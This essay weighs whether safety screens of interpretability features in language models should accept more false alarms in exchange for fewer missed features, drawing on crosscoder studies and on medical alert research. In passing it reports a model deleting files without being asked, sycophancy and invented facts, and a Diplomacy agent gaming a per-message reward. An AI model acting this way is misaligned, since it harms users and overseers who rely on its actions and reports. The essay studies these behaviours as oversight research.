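Anthropic also investigated why an earlier version of the model sometimes took destructive actions, such as deleting files without being asked. Researchers cut real transcripts off just before the action and had the model continue under steering. Steering toward peaceful or relaxed feelings made destructive actions more common, while steering toward frustration and paranoia made them less common, apparently because the model stopped to think more often. In unsteered transcripts, too, the directions for positive emotions were more active before destructive actions than before harmless pauses for thought.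 The researchers derived these directions from stories about emotions, not from a sparse autoencoder, but a screening model that read the description "peaceful and relaxed" would almost certainly answer NO.

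## Is a missed feature worse than a false alarm?

Jiralerspong and Bricken accept more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses. In a safety audit, they argue, missing a critical feature costs more than flagging a spurious one, because later tests such as steering can remove the spurious ones. They make this argument about their crosscoder, but it is also the natural defence of a permissive flagging prompt. For it to work there, five things have to be true:

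1. Missing a dangerous feature costs more than reviewing a harmless one.
2. Later checks remove the false alarms.
3. The developer can afford those checks.
4. Reviewers judge each feature as well in a long list as in a short one.
5. A more permissive screen catches more of the dangers that matter.

Jiralerspong and Bricken state only the first two. The argument holds up fairly well for a single audit with a few hundred flags. Its weakest point is the assumption that flagging more features will reveal more unforeseen dangers.

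### The cost of each error

Missing a feature for a behaviour such as deceiving users does harm only if nothing else catches the behaviour, and Jiralerspong and Bricken present their method as a complement to other tests. In the earlier example, where a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, a feature is worth flagging if it has at least a 1% chance of mattering. If other tests would catch nine in ten of the missed dangers, the expected harm from a miss falls to a tenth and the threshold rises to about 9%. A higher threshold may therefore be sensible for a well-tested subject such as bomb-making, but it stays at 1% for a danger that nobody has written a test for.

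A feature that the flagging prompt misses is also easier to recover than one that the crosscoder misses. If the crosscoder never learns a feature, there is nothing to find later, but an unflagged feature still has a description that someone can search for after users report a problem.

False alarms can waste time, and a plausible one may also mislead people. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of a language model during training to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. Thirty-two volunteers read pairs of short excerpts from the games and judged which came from later in training, with and without a hint about how the model's behaviour had changed. Of the 12 hints based on groups of learned features, seven improved accuracy, one of them by 52 percentage points. The other five did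 not, and a hint about negotiating in foreign languages lowered accuracy by 28 points, partly because some pairs contained no such negotiation.

Each hint received about 15 responses, so the individual figures are rough. But three developers of the game environment had judged most hints of this kind worth exploring, so a feature can look useful to experts and still make people's judgements worse.

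### Do later checks remove the false alarms?

The best reason to favour recall is that steering can remove a harmless feature from the shortlist but cannot recover one that the screen missed. However, the later checks also produce errors, and a longer list leads to more of them.

The table uses invented numbers. It assumes that steering confirms 80% of the flagged features that matter and wrongly confirms 2% of those that don't.

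| | Permissive screen | Strict screen |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged features** | 1,063 | 250 |
| **Flagged features that matter** | 20 | 16 |
| **Correctly confirmed** | 16 | about 13 |
| **Wrongly confirmed** | about 21 | about 5 |
| **Share of confirmed features that matter** | 43% | 73% |

The permissive screen leads to three more correct findings and 16 more wrong ones. A developer might accept that, but would then have to repeat the tests on every confirmed feature, with new prompts and with random features for comparison.

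### What the checks cost

In the table below, the 251 flags are Qwen's, and the 1,063 are those of all four models in the crosscoder study. A reviewer can read a feature's description and glance at its passages in one minute. Ten minutes also leaves time to sample weaker activations and look for a similar feature in the other model. The short steering test uses 3 prompts at 11 strengths, as Jiralerspong and Bricken did for exclusivity. The full test uses 30 prompts at 17 strengths, as they did for Chinese government alignment.

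| | 251 flags | 1,063 flags |
|---|---|---|
| **Review at 1 minute each** | 4 hours | 18 hours |
| **Review at 10 minutes each** | 42 hours | 177 hours |
| **Short steering test** | about 8,300 answers | about 35,000 answers |
| **Full steering test** | about 128,000 answers | about 542,000 answers |

A judge model has to rate every answer in the full test. For 1,063 features, this would take slightly more queries than the 500,000 or so that Jiralerspong and Bricken used for the automatic descriptions and scores in each comparison.

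Human time is the tighter limit. The full test needs 30 suitable prompts and a scoring guide for each behaviour. If preparing these takes two hours per feature, 1,063 features would take one person about a year. A model could draft the prompts, but a person would still have to decide which behaviour to look for.

The checks become manageable if the developer gives every flagged feature the short test and only the most promising 5% the full one. For Qwen, this means 42 hours of review and about 26 hours of preparation for 13 features, or less than two weeks of work for one person. That is reasonable before a major release, but a developer who compares a new version every week would need almost two people working on it full time.

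### Do people review long lists as carefully?

In many kinds of visual search, people miss more targets when targets are rare. In the original experiment, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, and the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, trained radiologists and airport security staff are also susceptible to this effect.

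Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested the effect at a working hospital. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with visible cancers and 50 without cancer into the normal work of 14 radiologists. Cancer remained rare, rising from about 0.3% of cases to about 1%. Six of the radiologists later read only those 100 cases, half of which had cancer, in a single session. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the session. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six radiologists in the later session. Another difference between the settings was that the radiologists knew the later session was an experiment, but that would more likely have made them less careful than more careful.

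*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more reluctant to report one, by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. Professionals showed no reliable difference from novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so publication bias may have inflated the average.

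A permissive screen makes important features rarer on the reviewer's list. In the earlier example, the permissive screen had 95% recall and 9% precision, and the strict one had 70% recall and 26% precision. Suppose reviewers of the permissive list miss 30% of the important features on it, like the radiologists in the clinic, and reviewers of the strict list miss only 12%. The permissive screen and its reviewers would then find 67% of all important features, compared with 62% for the strict screen and its reviewers, so its advantage would shrink from 25 percentage points to five. The permissive screen would do worse only if its reviewers missed more than about 35%. These assumptions are harsh on the permissive screen, because targets differ much less in rarity between the two lists than between the two mammogram settings.

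Research on clinicians suggests that the number of alerts also matters. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians, who received almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeated reminders. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, and clinicians did not become less responsive to new reminders over time. The study was observational, so clinicians who received more reminders may have differed in other ways. The paper also cites a review of earlier research that found no relationship between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians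 overrode.

Ignoring an alert is often the right decision. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined 38,409 alerts about very severe drug interactions at a teaching hospital. Prescribers overrode 88.2% of them, but pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. A high override rate can therefore mean bad alerts rather than careless clinicians. The danger is that people stop checking alerts. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of patient monitoring, reports mainly negative effects in 30 of 48 studies of alerts. In some cases, staff ignored or disabled alarms, including ones that could have signalled that a patient was getting worse.

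No published study seems to have measured whether people reviewing learned features become less accurate as the list gets longer. Yan and colleagues believed their study was the first to test whether such features help people with a practical task, but they did not vary the length of the list or the rarity of useful features.

Reviewing features is easier than medical screening in some ways and harder in others. Reviewers don't have a patient waiting, can take breaks and can return to a feature they were unsure about. But they have to judge whether a feature is "relevant to safety", which has no clear boundary, whereas a tumour is either there or not. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items into categories without learning whether they were right. When one category became rare, people began to include milder cases in it. Feature reviewers might likewise start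 to find ordinary violence alarming after hours of seeing nothing worse.

Immediate feedback tends to have the opposite effect. It made people in the visual search studies even more reluctant to report rare targets, probably because it kept confirming that nothing was there. If reviewers saw a steering result after each judgement, and nearly all the results showed no effect, they might become too quick to dismiss features. Judging a whole batch before seeing any steering results may work better.

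### Does a wider net catch unforeseen dangers?

Lowering the threshold of a screen with a fixed list of concerns doesn't make it better at finding dangers that nobody thought to list. With a lower threshold for violence, for example, the screen might flag features for reports of boxing matches as well as descriptions of torture. It would flag more features and its recall would rise, but only for violence.

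The crosscoder study contains evidence that even familiar concerns can be hard to recognize from feature descriptions. In a separate experiment, Jiralerspong and Bricken found directions, without using the crosscoder, that made Llama behave in evil or sycophantic ways or invent facts. They then listed the ten crosscoder features closest to each direction.

| Behaviour | Descriptions of some of the closest features |
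|---|---|
| **Evil** | Torture and sadism; manipulation and exploitation; prompts that try to bypass safety measures; fraud |
| **Inventing facts** | Formal or technical writing; corporate or legal language; numbered lists; colons and spaces in structured data |
| **Sycophancy** | Emotional first-person language and narcissistic personalities; sarcasm and exaggeration; informal blogs; greetings from an assistant |

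A screening model would flag most of the features in the first row and few or none in the other two. The matches were weak (the highest cosine similarity was 0.38), so these features may contribute little to the behaviours. If so, no single feature in the collection represents sycophancy or invention well, and lowering the flagging threshold would not help.

One good reply to this objection is that the flagging prompt also has an open category. The unexpected copyright feature supports this, because it passed the filter without being on the list. But this is one success, and nobody knows how many other unlisted concerns the screen rejected. What gets flagged under an open category also depends on the screening model, which will probably flag the same dangers that everyone else would think of.

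The other reply is that comparing models with a crosscoder requires no list of concerns. The case for recall is therefore stronger for the crosscoder than for the flagging prompt, which applies a list of harms to the features the crosscoder finds.

Anthropic suggests that comparing an updated model with its predecessor could have revealed the sycophancy that appeared in OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025. This is plausible, but Jiralerspong and Bricken report that in preliminary experiments their method struggled to compare a base model with a fine-tuned version of it, and a developer checking an update would often face a similar comparison. Even if the method had found the relevant features, the flagging prompt might have rejected them if their descriptions were like those in the last row of the table.

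Asking the screening model a different question may catch more unforeseen dangers than lowering the threshold. Yan and colleagues had a model rate features from 1 to 5 for how much they helped to explain the Diplomacy player's behaviour, without mentioning harm. One of the features they found was about duplicate messages, which made sense because the player earned a small reward for each message it sent. While investigating, they discovered that the habit had spread to diary entries, which the player had also begun to duplicate even though they earned no reward. A screen for harmful content would be unlikely to have flagged the duplicate messages that led to this discovery.

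### Ways to soften the trade-off

Ranking the flags would show reviewers where to start. *TiAb Review Plugin* (2026) describes a tool for selecting medical studies. A language model gives each study a probability of being relevant, and the reviewer chooses the threshold and sees the model's reasons and supporting passages. Some evidence suggests that ranking also changes how people respond. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* cites a comparison in which clinicians accepted all of the most severe drug alerts when the system sorted alerts by severity, but only 34% when it did not. The comparison covered only two hospitals, which may have differed in other ways.

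Yan and colleagues found that in 75% of cases, the automatic rating agreed with experts on whether a feature was worth exploring. That agreement is high enough to use the rating to decide which features to read first, but not to discard the rest.

**Grouping** similar flags reduces repetitive review. In the study of very severe drug alerts, one combination of two types of blood thinner accounted for almost half the alerts. Similarly, 490 of the 1,063 flags on the crosscoder shortlist are about sex or violence. Reviewing those at ten minutes each would take about 82 hours. If a model sorted them into 50 groups and a reviewer spent half an hour on each group, the review would take 25 hours.

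Grouping may also make features more informative. Yan and colleagues gave a judge model the same task as their volunteers, with and without a hint. Hints from groups of features significantly improved its accuracy in 26 of 29 cases, compared with 9 of 20 for single features. The experts also judged 85% of the grouped hints worth exploring, compared with 63% of the single ones. Grouping may not explain the whole difference, because the researchers first removed features with low ratings. In a safety review, the main risk of grouping is that a dangerous feature goes unnoticed in a group of ordinary ones, so reviewers should look at both the most and least typical members of each group.

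A second, stricter screen can shorten the list before people see it. If the first screen has 95% recall and the second keeps 95% of the relevant features that the first one passes, overall recall is about 90%. The second screen should use information beyond the same ten passages, such as weaker activations, promoted tokens or the results of the short steering test. Running it on 1,063 features would add very little to the total cost.

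Comparing several screening models, or several runs of one model, can show which decisions are uncertain. For selecting research papers, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) recommends running a model several times, accepting only unanimous decisions and sending the rest to a person. A feature screen could drop the features that every model rejects and rank those that every model flags above the disputed ones. This favours recall, but models can agree and still be wrong, especially about features that sound harmless, such as those for formal writing.

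A model can also check the reviewers. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026) found that language models flagged papers that people had wrongly excluded. Adding a second person may help less than expected. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce misses of rare targets, including having two people search together. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms. Feature reviewers could try this by starting each session with a few features whose effects are already known. They could also mix known cases into the normal work, as Evans and colleagues suggest, to see how many important features they miss.

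**Random review of unflagged features** is the only one of these measures that doesn't depend on the screen's definition of harm. A small sample cannot establish high recall, but reviewing 50 unflagged features takes only about eight hours, and one important feature among them could reveal a whole category that the prompt leaves out. Nobody seems to have tested how often this happens.

### When a strict screen is better

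The case for recall depends on a person checking each flag before anyone acts on it. If a flag automatically changes the model, a false alarm can do damage. A developer who suppressed every flagged feature would probably remove some safeguards, including the copyright feature and others that help the model refuse dangerous requests. Automatic changes would require a strict screen, and even a correct flag would not be enough to justify them, because it identifies what a feature is about, not how it affects the model's behavior.

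Using flags to choose training data is less drastic, but it also skips the review. When Li, Yu and colleagues chose training examples using a language model's labels, the trained models refused more harmless requests than models trained on examples chosen by feature activity. The labels may not be the only cause, but a developer could not have corrected them later.

Strictness also makes sense for a feature that monitors a model in use. If a monitor with a false-positive rate of 1% screens a million conversations a day, it raises about 10,000 false alarms a day, too many to check by steering the model. An auditor who has only a published list of features and no access to the model can't use steering to remove false alarms either, and so should report only the features with strong evidence from the passages themselves.
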